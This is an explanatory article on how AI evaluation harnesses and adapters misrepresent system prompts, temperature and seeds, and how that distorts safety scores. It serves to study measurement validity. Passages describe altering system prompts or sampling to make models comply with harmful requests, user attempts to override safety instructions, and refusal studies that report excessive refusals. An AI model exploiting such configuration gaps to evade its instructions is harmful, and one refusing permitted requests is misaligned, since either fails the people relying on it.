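# When a Generic Test Harness Misrepresents the Interface of the System Under Test

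## How an evaluation harness talks to the system it tests

An evaluation harness is software that sends test prompts to an AI system, collects the replies and scores them. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups run harnesses to find out what a system can do and, in safety testing, how often it complies with harmful requests. The system under test is whatever answers the prompts, which may be a bare language model, a model behind a company's API (the interface through which one program sends requests to another), or a whole application that contains a model.

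According to Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an evaluation harness supplies instructions and tools, runs many tasks at once, records the steps, grades the outputs and adds up the results. The guide distinguishes this from an agent harness, the software around a model that handles its tool calls and lets it act on its own. When someone tests an agent, the agent harness is part of the system under test.

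### One request for every system

Connecting a hundred tests to a hundred systems would take ten thousand pieces of code if each pair needed its own. If every test uses one shared request format, and every system has one piece of code that reads that format, two hundred pieces are enough.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, built a library called ModelGauge on this reasoning. According to ModelGauge's *Design Philosophy*, the library should scale to hundreds of tests and hundreds of systems, and neither side's code gets to see which test or which system is on the other end. This makes it harder for a system to behave specially for a test it recognises. It also means that a test cannot adjust its request for a system that lacks one of the fields. That job falls to the adapter, the code in a harness that turns the common request into one a particular system accepts,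 and turns the reply back. (Stanford's HELM, another harness, uses the same word for something else: Stanford defines an adapter by its strategy for making a prompt out of a test item.)

MLCommons archived ModelGauge in October 2024 and moved some of its code into ModelBench, the software for its AILuminate safety benchmark. ModelBench kept the design, and its 2025 guide, *Adding A New SUT (System Under Test)*, still relies on the ModelGauge documentation to explain how to write an adapter. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, in maintenance mode since June 2026, and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, also put models from many companies behind a single interface. Inspect's *Using Models* lists 25 built-in providers and local runtimes, from OpenAI's API to programs that run a model on the tester's own machine.

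The shared request is structured like a chat because commercial APIs use that structure. An article that O'Reilly republished traces the format to an OpenAI endpoint that takes a list of user and assistant messages and returns the next message, a format that much of the industry then copied. MLCommons' *Technical Users* requires a system to have a chat-style interface before AILuminate can test it, although the system may use one model, several models, or a mixture of models and other algorithms.

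### What the fields mean

A typical request contains messages and settings. Each message is a turn labelled with its author's role, "user" for the person or "assistant" for the model. A test may send a single user turn or a whole history, including assistant turns that the system never generated. The system prompt holds instructions from the developer or operator. It is separate from the user's messages, and models usually give it priority over them.

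Temperature controls how much chance goes into the reply. A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a score. The software divides the scores by the temperature T before it turns them into probabilities, so that token i with score z_i gets

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has an 88 percent chance of being chosen at temperature T = 1, 98 percent at T = 0.5, and 73 percent at T = 2. A test in Inspect can request any temperature between 0 and 2.

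The token limit caps the length of the reply. A model that reaches it stops, even in the middle of a sentence. If the test sets no limit, the default depends on the model.

The common request can also carry many fields that only some systems accept. Inspect's reference pages list six providers for the random seed (a number meant to make sampling repeatable) and four for top_k, which limits sampling to the k most likely tokens.

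### How a conversation becomes one string

The list of labelled turns is a convenience. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model, like other language models of its kind, only continues a sequence of tokens. A rule called the chat template turns the labelled messages into that sequence by writing them one after another and inserting special tokens to mark who is speaking.

Chat models can need different markers even when they are fine-tuned from the same base model. Hugging Face compares two such models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Mistral's template wraps each user message in opening and closing instruction markers and puts no role marker before the assistant's messages, while Zephyr's puts a role marker before every message. The same three-turn conversation therefore produces two different strings, and either model performs drastically worse when given the other's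 markers.

The template can also end the string with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which developers call the generation prompt. Without this marker, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Harnesses have got both the chat template and the generation prompt wrong. According to HELM's 2025 release notes, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, the harness's client for Hugging Face models applied no chat template to chat models before version 0.5.6. Version 0.5.6 applied the template but omitted the generation prompt, which version 0.5.7 added. Neither mistake necessarily stops a run, since the model still receives a valid sequence of tokens and continues it. The harness then scores the model's response to a format it was not trained on.

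### One prompt through an adapter

ModelGauge's *SUT Demos*, a tutorial on connecting a new system, divides an adapter's work into three steps. The adapter translates the test's prompt into a request in the system's own format. It runs the system and keeps the full response in its original format. Then it translates that response into the common form that tests can score.

The tutorial's first system is a toy that reports whether a prompt has an even number of words. Its native request has one field, a string. When the prompt is "One two three four", the adapter copies it into that field. The system splits the string at the spaces, counts four words, and returns a native response containing the number 4 and the text "Yes". In the third step, the adapter copies "Yes" into the common reply. It leaves out the 4 because no test in ModelGauge uses it.

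The loss doesn't matter for this toy, but every later step works from the common reply and so can't use anything the adapter discarded. *Prompt Response Test*, ModelGauge's description of the library's most common kind of test, gives the steps in order: the harness collects the replies, has classifiers or human raters label them where the test needs that, computes a measurement for each item, and combines the measurements into a result.

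The toy doesn't handle conversations either, but its adapter declares that it accepts chat prompts as well as plain text. A helper function joins the turns into one string, and ModelGauge lets the adapter's author choose the format. That choice can change the answers. Suppose the format adds a one-word label such as "user:" before each turn. A single four-word turn becomes a five-word string, so the system answers "No" instead of "Yes". Two labels cancel out, so the answer changes only when the number of turns is odd. In those cases, the system would answer correctly for the string it received, but the test would mark the answer wrong because it was checking against the original prompt.

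The test's request can also include a token limit and a number of replies to produce, but the toy's native request has no field for either, so the adapter never reads them. MLCommons asks adapter authors to pass on every option their system can use, so adapters silently drop the rest.

A second demo system, an imaginary service that returns random words, does have a field for the token limit, but its adapter copies the number into the field that sets how many words to return. The maximum number of tokens in the common request therefore becomes an exact number of words in the native request. If a test allows up to 100 tokens, the service returns 100 words.

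The tutorial also has a system that gives one fixed reply to everything. In one version the reply is an apology and a refusal to help, and the system's declared abilities are text and chat, the same as the word counter's. This version would get full marks on a safety test that counted refusals. So a tester can infer from "accepts chat" that some code converts a chat into input the system can take, but can infer very little about what the system does with that input.

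### Five things that can happen to a field

The toy examples show most of what can happen to a field between the test and the system. All five outcomes occur in the layer that Anthropic provides for software written for OpenAI's API. A developer changes the address, the key and the model name, and requests in OpenAI's format then go to Claude. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documents what happens to each field.

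| Outcome | What it means | Example from Anthropic's layer |
|---|---|---|
| Passed unchanged | The value arrives with the same meaning, perhaps under a new name | The token limit |
| Rejected | The request fails with an error | A request for more than one reply |
| Dropped | The request goes ahead without the field, with or without a warning | The random seed, with no error |
| Translated | The system receives a different value, or the same text in a different place | System messages from anywhere in the conversation move to the front, joined into one |
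| Filled in | The system uses a value that the test did not request | On Claude 5 models, reasoning before the answer is on by default |

The outcome depends on the field, its value, and the model. On Claude 4.7 and later, Anthropic's layer returns an error for any temperature below 1, accepts 1, and lowers anything higher to 1, so a test set to 1.5 runs at 1.

Of the five outcomes, rejection is the most annoying but the least dangerous, because it produces no score. Harnesses and providers differ most in how they handle dropped settings. Many current models do not accept a temperature setting, and Inspect then removes the field and prints a warning. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, offers a thinking mode in which its models reason in writing before they answer. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, setting a temperature in this mode has no effect but causes no error, so that existing software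 keeps working. A tester who has not read that page has no reason to suspect that the setting was ignored.

One line of configuration can determine whether an unsupported field is rejected or dropped. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call many companies' models in OpenAI's format. By default, if a program sends a temperature of 0.2 to a model without that setting, the call fails with an exception, according to LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params*. With `drop_params` set to true, LiteLLM removes the field and sends the rest. Developers can also name particular fields to remove, or force LiteLLM to send a field unchanged.

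LiteLLM's `drop_params` option lets the same code run across providers, which is sensible for an ordinary product but riskier in a comparison. If a tester runs ten models at a temperature of 0.2 and three don't accept the setting, LiteLLM's default produces seven scores and three errors, and the tester has to decide what to do about the errors. With `drop_params` on, the tester gets ten scores, but three come from models running at some other temperature. The default is better for testing, though it only catches fields that LiteLLM lists as unsupported for that model. It can't detect when a provider accepts a field and then ignores it.

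Filled-in values are harder to notice because the request contains no field to check. When a test omits a value, any of several sources may supply it. Modular's serving software uses the user's value if there is one, otherwise the default that ships with the model, and otherwise its own default.

Requests often pass through more than one of these layers. Inspect can send its requests through a LiteLLM proxy, and the provider may then do its own translation. Even without a proxy, the route depends on the model. According to Inspect's *Model Providers*, requests to GPT-4 models go through one OpenAI interface by default, and requests to GPT-5 and later models go through another. A single conversion can also treat parts of the same field differently. According to LiteLLM's *v1/messages → /responses Parameter Mapping*, when LiteLLM converts a request from Anthropic's format to OpenAI's newer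 one, it joins the text blocks of a multi-block system prompt into one string, separated by line breaks, and drops any other blocks.

### Requested and effective settings

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, have a compact way of writing all this down. A system L that receives a prompt P produces a reply

R = L(P; φ),

where φ (the Greek letter phi) is the configuration: the system prompt, the temperature, the method for choosing tokens, the token limit and whatever other settings govern L. They leave φ out of the formula when only one configuration is in play.

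With an adapter between the test and the system, there are two configurations. The requested settings, φ_req, are those the test specified, and the effective settings, φ_eff, are those under which the system produced its reply, L(P; φ_eff). A harness that logs only the requested settings records that reply under φ_req. φ_req and φ_eff are equal when every field passes through unchanged and no component adds a value. They can also be equal by coincidence, as when a harness drops a temperature of 1 and the model's default is also 1. They differ on DeepSeek's v4-flash model when a request for "xhigh" reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before it answers) runs at "high".

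Fields that a test leaves unset can also affect its results. In March 2025 a user of vLLM (2025), a program for serving open models, found that adding temperature did not have the expected effect on the model Qwen2.5-VL. A developer traced this to a change in defaults: the server had begun to take missing values from a file that ships with the model. For this model the file set top_k to 1, which allows only the most likely token to be chosen, so temperature has no effect. The developer closed the report as a change of default behaviour and not a bug. That is fair as a judgment about the software, but a tester would still get replies unaffected by the requested temperature, even though the server had not discarded it.

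The prompt P can also change before it reaches the system. Flattening a conversation history rewrites P, and an adapter that puts the system prompt in the user's message moves that text from φ to P.

Safety scores are sensitive to the configuration because changing it is one way to attack a system. Chouldechova and colleagues count changes to the system prompt or to the method of choosing tokens among the ways to get a model to comply with harmful requests. A system's attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that the system complied. If two systems get the same φ_req but run under different φ_eff, a gap between their attack success rates may come from the adapters rather than the systems.

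## What happens to the system prompt

Some testers send a system prompt to see how a model behaves under the instructions a real developer would give it, and others to see whether a user can persuade the model to abandon those instructions. Both need the text to arrive as a system prompt, which depends on the model's chat template, the software that serves the model, and how the adapter handles models with no system role.

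### Where the text can end up

In the simplest case, the model has a separate system role, as Google's Gemma 4 family of open models does. According to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, the system text gets its own turn before the first user turn. That turn can also hold tool definitions and the control token that switches on thinking mode. An adapter that drops the system turn can therefore remove the model's instructions and also switch off its reasoning.

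Earlier Gemma models had no system role. An early version of Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* said that Google had not trained them with system instructions at any stage of fine-tuning. The current version instead says that Gemma models up to the third generation work with two roles, user and model, and that developers should put system-level instructions in the first user message. In its example, an instruction to reply like a pirate appears above the user's question, and the model follows it. So merging the system prompt into the user message can work well enough when nothing else in the conversation contradicts the instruction.

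Some templates raise an error when given a system message, so the tester has to find a workaround. In *System prompts CAN be enabled with this model*, Hugging Face user lunahr offered a modified template for a Gemma 2 model that writes the system text before the first turn, with no role marker. The template also checks that user and assistant turns alternate, and it counts the system message as the first item, so a conversation that opens with a user message fails. A tester who used this template to compare the model with and without a system prompt would get no scores for the runs without one.

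Software can also add a system prompt when the test sends none. One template in text-generation-webui, a program for running open models locally, inserted a default sentence promising "helpful, detailed, accurate, uncensored responses". A safety tester would hardly have chosen the last adjective. The template should have added the sentence only when a conversation had no system message of its own. According to the code change in text-generation-webui's *Fix custom system messages in instruction templates*, the template stored the result of its search in a variable that lost its value when the search loop ended, so the default went in every time. This is an old bug in one program, and it can't show how common such defaults are. But it does show that leaving the field empty doesn't guarantee a run without a system prompt. (Chatbot products often add hidden system prompts of their own, which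 a tester cannot remove.)

A correct template inside a model's file doesn't guarantee that the model will be run with that template. In a forum post, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user found that Hugging Face was serving some compressed Gemma 4 files with a different template from the one inside the file. The served template writes the marker for the beginning of the text only when there is a system message, so removing the system prompt also removes the marker unless the software running the model adds it.

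Developers sometimes advise against using a system prompt. In the model card for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, DeepSeek tells users to put all instructions in the user prompt, including when benchmarking. An updated version, DeepSeek-R1-0528, supports system prompts, according to NVIDIA's page for the model. An adapter that treats both versions as "DeepSeek-R1" will either use a system prompt with the original, against DeepSeek's advice, or needlessly move the system prompt's text into the user prompt for the update.

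A tester of the original R1 must either send a system prompt against the developer's advice or move its text into the user message, which makes the request different from the one other models receive. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, kept the request the same. They ran two smaller models distilled from R1 under 72 system prompts, and those two came last among 13 models at refusing unsafe requests while answering safe ones. Using the system role may have contributed to this result, as may the study's 512-token cap on replies, which is tight for models that reason at length before answering. The models may also be worse at the task.

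### One request as three strings

Suppose a test sends the system prompt "Do not give medical advice." and the user message "How much ibuprofen can I take?" The table shows what the model receives under three of these conventions. Words in italics stand for special tokens, and the table omits the beginning-of-text marker.

| Convention | String the model receives |
|---|---|
| Separate system turn (Gemma 4) | *system turn opens* Do not give medical advice. *turn closes* *user turn opens* How much ibuprofen can I take? *turn closes* *model turn opens* |
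| Merged into the first user turn (Gemma 3 and earlier) | *user turn opens* Do not give medical advice. *blank line* How much ibuprofen can I take? *turn closes* *model turn opens* |
| Placed before the first turn (lunahr's template) | Do not give medical advice. *user turn opens* How much ibuprofen can I take? *turn closes* *model turn opens* |

The strings contain the same eleven words in the same order and differ only in their markers. In the first, an operator has forbidden medical advice and a user has asked for some. In the second, one person has done both. In the third, the prohibition is not attributed to anyone and appears where the model may have seen little or no text during fine-tuning. An adapter that drops the system prompt would send only the question, and the model's answer would count as a failure to follow an instruction the model never received.

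### Why the markers carry weight

Models prioritize text in the system turn because developers train them to, and researchers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy. The version in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks the system prompt highest, followed by the user, the conversation history, and tool output. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes the hierarchy, which determines which instruction prevails when two conflict, from ordinary instruction following, which concerns whether a model does what an instruction asks.

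Wallace and colleagues, then at OpenAI, formalised the ranking in 2024. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), they trained models on synthetic examples of conflicting instructions so that higher-priority instructions would override lower-priority ones. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a more recent method, in which Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user prompts in the training data to conflict with the system prompts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model being trained for obeying the system prompt, rejecting the conflicting part of the user's request, and helping with the rest.

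A model can be trained to follow the system prompt when the user contradicts it. If an adapter moves a safety instruction from the system prompt into the user's message, a later request to ignore the instruction comes from the same role as the instruction. The training then gives the model no reason to prefer the instruction, and in ordinary conversation people do change their minds. This matters most in tests where a user tries to override a safety instruction, and much less in tests where the user makes a harmful request without trying to override anything.

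This assumes that the training worked, and the evidence for that is mixed. According to the survey in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, the 2025 benchmark IHEval found that performance drops sharply when instructions conflict, and that stating the hierarchy in the prompt helps little. The same survey reports that *Control Illusion*, also from 2025, found that models respond more to socially framed cues of authority than to the intended ranking of instructions.

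The most direct measurement of what the system role adds comes from Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They wrote 41 pairs of instructions that cannot both be obeyed, such as replying in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain prose, and used simple programs to check which one a reply followed. In one condition, the two instructions arrived in different roles, one from the system and one from the user. In a control condition, both arrived in the user's message. The researchers then calculated

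system authority = (share following the system instruction) − (share following the same instruction when both come from the user).

A positive value means the system role gives an instruction extra weight. Zero means the role makes no difference, and a negative value means the instruction would have carried more weight in the user's message.

| Model | System authority |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
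| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Two Llama models | −0.26 and −0.29 |

All eight models followed each instruction at least 94 percent of the time when nothing contradicted it, so the differences don't come from instructions that were too hard. Gemma-3-27B's template merges system text into the user's turn, so the model receives nearly the same string in both conditions, which almost guarantees similar results. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call this a plausible explanation for the missing effect.

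The negative values complicate the argument about lost rank. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only a tenth of the conflicts, less often than its behaviour in the control condition would predict. For that model, an adapter that merged the system prompt into the user's message might make the instruction stronger. A tester therefore can't correct for merging by assuming that it always lowers a safety score, because both the size and the direction of the error vary between models. The conflicting instructions were also rules about format, wording and style, chosen because a program can check them. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether conflicts over safety would show the same pattern.

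A missing system role is arguably a real weakness that belongs in a model's score, since a developer who builds a product on Gemma 3 will also have to merge the system prompt text just as the adapter did. But if the adapter drops the text, or merges it for a model that has a working system role, the score describes a setup that no sensible developer would use. Testers could detect dropped text before the run by giving the model a simple system instruction that has a visible effect on the reply.

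Many harnesses use a model as the judge, and these judges can also get the ranking wrong. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when system and user prompts conflict, judge models tend to prefer a reply that follows the user and violates the system prompt. On its examples from IHEval, which contain many such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A system could therefore lose points for following its safety instructions.

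### Moving information between roles

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) studied whether bias depends on where information is placed. They told six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google which of 50 demographic groups the user belonged to, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Each model then wrote short descriptions of all 50 groups, and a classifier scored how negative each description was.

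For each group described, the researchers took the most negative score across all the audiences and subtracted the least negative. The difference is near zero if the model describes centrists the same way to everyone, and large if it describes them harshly to socialists but neutrally to others. For five of the six models, the average difference across groups was larger when the audience's identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The increase was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o, while GPT-4o mini showed practically no change (−0.003). Claude 3.5 Sonnet said centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them as drawing on ideas from both left and right when the user's message gave the same identity.

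The two versions differed in wording as well as position, although the title suggests that position alone made the difference. The user's message said only "I am" followed by the group. The system prompt named the group and also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That extra instruction encourages the model to adopt the audience's views, and it could account for much of the gap. Neumann and colleagues found a similar pattern when the models ranked cases for scarce resources such as organ transplants. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, the system version, which again included the extra instruction, moved the rankings further from those the model gave without demographic information.

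The study shows that two natural ways of telling a model about its user can produce different answers. It doesn't show how much the answers would change if an adapter moved a system prompt without changing its wording. The control condition in *How Language Models Choose Sides* is better evidence on that question, even though its subject is formatting.

### How much the system prompt changes refusals

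Gupta and Tanwisuth ran the broadest test of how the system prompt's wording affects refusals. Their 72 prompts, mentioned earlier, cover eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, or asking for clarification, each written at three levels of detail and in three wordings. Prompts that stressed refusal raised the share of refusals to 20.8 percent of replies, from 15.5 percent under the other kinds. Refusals rose with detail too, from 14.5 percent with vague wording to 17.4 percent when the prompt also said what to do in doubtful cases.

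A higher refusal rate can mean that a model has become better at spotting harmful requests, or only that it refuses more of everything. To separate the two, Gupta and Tanwisuth used signal detection theory, a method from psychology for analysing yes-or-no decisions. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z turns each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Then

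d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The first number, d′, measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The second, c, measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower c means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests.

The system prompt mostly moved c. It averaged 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusal, and every one of the 13 models shifted in that direction. The differences in d′ were smaller and less consistent. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average in the study, the formulas turn this shift in c into the following rates:

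| System prompt stresses | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | 74% | 4% |
| Refusing | 82% | 7% |

A test that contained only harmful requests would show a refusal rate eight percentage points higher, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of a safer model. An adapter that dropped the system prompt for one system but kept it for another could create such a gap. Gupta and Tanwisuth report that XSTest, a 2024 benchmark for needless refusals, similarly found that safety-oriented system prompts can increase both appropriate and excessive refusals.

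The exact figures deserve some caution. The judge was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, that saw only the reply. Its final labels matched a single human rater's on 72 of 105 replies. But most of the disagreements concerned partial help, and the two agreed on 18 of the 21 replies that the human called refusals. The three proprietary models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, contributed only 28 to 30 requests each to the refusal analysis, against 850 for the open models. The study also included runs with no system prompt but left them out of its main statistical comparison, because an absent prompt has no level of detail. The results therefore measure the effect of replacing one system prompt with another, and are only indirect evidence about what happens when an adapter drops the system prompt.

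### When the surrounding prompt decides the score

Outside safety testing, the words around a test item can determine almost the whole result. In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) describe a system at PayPal that predicts how people will react to a product or policy change and recommends one of five actions, such as shipping the change or delaying it. One of its models scored 0 percent with a generic instruction prompt and 73 percent with the deployed application's prompt, with the same weights and test cases both times.

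There were only 11 cases, so 73 percent means eight correct answers. A standard 95 percent interval runs from about 43 to 90 percent for eight out of 11, and from 0 to about 26 percent for zero out of 11. The prompt clearly had a large effect, but 11 cases are too few to estimate its size precisely. Under the generic prompt, the model gave answers outside the five permitted labels, such as "rollback". The scoring code marked these wrong, although the model's judgment had not collapsed. Fine-tuning had tied its output format closely to one prompt.

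A second experiment in the same study is more useful because it used 50 cases and compared several models. Khedar and colleagues added one block of text that defined the five actions and discouraged hedging.

| Model | Without definitions | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B | 62% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |

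The fine-tuned model beat all three larger models by a statistically significant margin when the prompt omitted the label definitions, but the study detected no significant difference between it and any of the three when the prompt included them. A tester who had used only the prompt without definitions would have published a ranking that depended on which model had already learned what the labels meant. Safety tests that require a reply in a fixed format carry the same risk, though *Augur* did not measure safety.

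In *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, Commey (2026) studied the more ordinary change of adding a general-purpose system prompt and a set of sensible-sounding rules. Commey ran Llama 3 8B with its original task-specific prompts, with a short system wrapper about following instructions, with the generic rules added to the user's message, and with both the wrapper and the rules.

| Task | Original | Wrapper only | Rules only | Both |
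|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data (20 cases) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Answering from supplied sources (15 cases) | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Following instructions (15 cases) | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 66.7% |

Every change in the table amounts to two test cases. Five repeats gave identical results, which shows that the model was deterministic at temperature 0 but does not make 15 cases more representative. Qwen 2.5 7B's results changed in the same directions on the last two tasks, by one case each, and did not change on extraction.

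Commey concludes that the wrapper has no effect and that the rules lower the score. That holds for extraction but fits the other two tasks less well. In those tasks, neither addition changed the score alone, but the two together lowered it by two cases in one task and raised it by two in the other. If the pattern is real, a tester who tried the wrapper by itself would have found it harmless and left it in the harness.

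## Temperature, sampling and reasoning effort

Many testers request a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the token with the highest score. They want repeat runs to give the same replies and to need only one reply per prompt. As of late 2026, several leading models no longer accept this setting. Most of them offer a newer setting, reasoning effort, whose values mean different things on different models.

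### What a dropped zero does to a refusal

Suppose a model has read a harmful request, and its next token will begin either a refusal or a compliant answer. Call the refusing token's lead in score Δ (the Greek letter delta). If no other token has a realistic chance, the temperature formula given earlier, known as the softmax, reduces to

p(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ / T)).

With a lead of 2, the probabilities are:

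| Temperature | Probability of complying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.12 |

The sampling formula divides by the temperature, so software handles a temperature of 0 separately, by always taking the most likely token. If an adapter drops the 0 and the model's default is 1, a model that would never have complied at 0 complies about one time in eight, while the log may still show a temperature of 0.

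The size of the change depends on the lead. If the non-compliant token leads by 10, the model would comply only about once in 22,000 tries at temperature 1, so the dropped field hardly matters. Dropping the field can also make compliance less likely. When the compliant token leads by 2, changing the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers the probability of complying from 1 to 0.88.

An attack success rate averages over prompts that favor refusal and prompts that favor compliance. If refusal is ahead by 2 on nine prompts and compliance is ahead by 2 on one, the expected rate is 10 percent at temperature 0 and about 20 percent at temperature 1. With five prompts of each kind, it is 50 percent at both temperatures, although individual replies at temperature 1 will vary from run to run.

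This arithmetic covers a single token. A real reply contains hundreds, and a reasoning model samples a long chain of thought before answering, so the effect of temperature on refusals has to be measured.

### How often temperature changes the verdict

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose five replies at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

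| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Averaged over the models, the share rises from 7.8 percent at temperature 0 to 19.4 percent at temperature 1. Larsen also found that a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label from repeated runs 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. A tester who plans for one reply per prompt and then loses the temperature setting therefore gets noisier results than expected.

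Larsen found the lowest average compliance rate, 3.0 percent, at temperature 1. The toy calculation would predict more compliance at higher temperatures, because the models tend to refuse most of these prompts. Larsen suggests that the models wrote less coherent replies at temperature 1, which failed to engage with the request. If so, the models would look safer mainly because their replies were less coherent.

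Much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies agreed. By that measure, 89 percent of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22 percent of the hacking requests. A safety test about weapons or self-harm would probably be steadier. The models are also small, so the results don't show how a large reasoning model behaves when its temperature changes. Outside testers can no longer run that experiment on many large reasoning models.

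### Sampling fields in late 2026

Anthropic withdrew its sampling fields in stages. Its API already returned an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for a non-default temperature, top_k or top_p (which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together reach a given probability). According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a new API version followed on October 21, 2026, and the company's new Python library uses it by default.

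The new version rejects all three fields, so Inspect no longer sends them to any Claude model and logs a warning when a test sets one. This also applies to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which accepted a temperature under the earlier version. A tester who uses this year's software to repeat last year's run at temperature 0 gets the default temperature instead.

According to UK AISI's *Reasoning*, part of Inspect's documentation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and most later models reason by default and reject a temperature while reasoning, so Inspect drops the field with a warning. A tester can turn reasoning off so that Inspect sends the temperature, but this changes the system far more than the temperature would. That option isn't available for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reason and reject a temperature at every effort level.

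In *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Google strongly recommended leaving the sampling fields unchanged. The API now ignores temperature, top_p and top_k on Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, and on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google has announced that later generations will return an error instead.

*Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model's page on Google Cloud, lists a default temperature of 1.0, top_p of 0.95 and top_k of 64. Setting a frequency or presence penalty, which discourages repetition, causes an error. So a request that sets the temperature to 0 runs at temperature 1, but fails if it also sets a penalty.

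| Model and route | What happens to a requested temperature of 0 |
|---|---|
| Any Claude model, through Inspect | Inspect removes it and logs a warning |
| Claude Opus 4.7, through OpenRouter | OpenRouter ignores it |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, through Inspect | Inspect removes it with a warning |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, through Inspect | Inspect sends it only if the test turns reasoning off |
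| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google's API ignores it |
| Kimi K3, through Inspect | Inspect does not send it, because the model uses fixed sampling |
| DeepSeek models in thinking mode | DeepSeek's API ignores it |

The route a request takes can determine whether the tester learns that the sampling settings were not applied. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the sampling fields on Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic's own API rejects the same request.

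If every model in a test ignores the temperature setting, the test loses less than it might seem, because each model runs as its developer intends and roughly as customers will use it. Comparison is harder when only some of the models ignore it. An open model on the tester's own server will usually run at temperature 0 if the tester requests it, while the commercial models in the same results table run at 1 or at a value their developers haven't published.

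### Temperatures that arrive with another meaning

A provider can also accept the number and use a different one. DeepSeek's model card for DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open model from March 2025, published a conversion between the temperature in an API request and the temperature the model runs at:

T_model = 0.3 × T_api, for T_api from 0 to 1

T_model = T_api − 0.7, for T_api above 1 and up to 2.

DeepSeek reasoned that many customers leave the API temperature at 1, while the model works best at 0.3. The conversion gives those customers the better value without requiring them to change anything. But a tester who downloaded the weights and set the temperature to 1 sampled at 1. In the earlier example with a lead of 2, the probability of complying is 0.12 on the tester's machine and 0.001 through the API, yet both logs record a temperature of 1. Only a requested temperature of 0 passed through the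 API unchanged.

DeepSeek's current models run in thinking mode by default, and the temperature setting has no effect in that mode, so the conversion matters mainly for interpreting older results.

Checking the temperature alone is not always enough. In the vLLM case described earlier, a default top_k of 1 meant the requested temperature had no effect.

### Random seeds

Two requests with the same random seed, prompt and settings should in principle give the same reply. Pan's *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored* lists several places where a request can lose its seed. A gateway may not support the seed field, or the provider may accept the field and discard it, as Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible layer does, and the request succeeds either way.

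Even when the seed reaches the model, it does not guarantee identical replies. At temperature 0 the seed has no effect because there are no random draws, yet the replies can still differ. Pan describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 and received 80 distinct replies.

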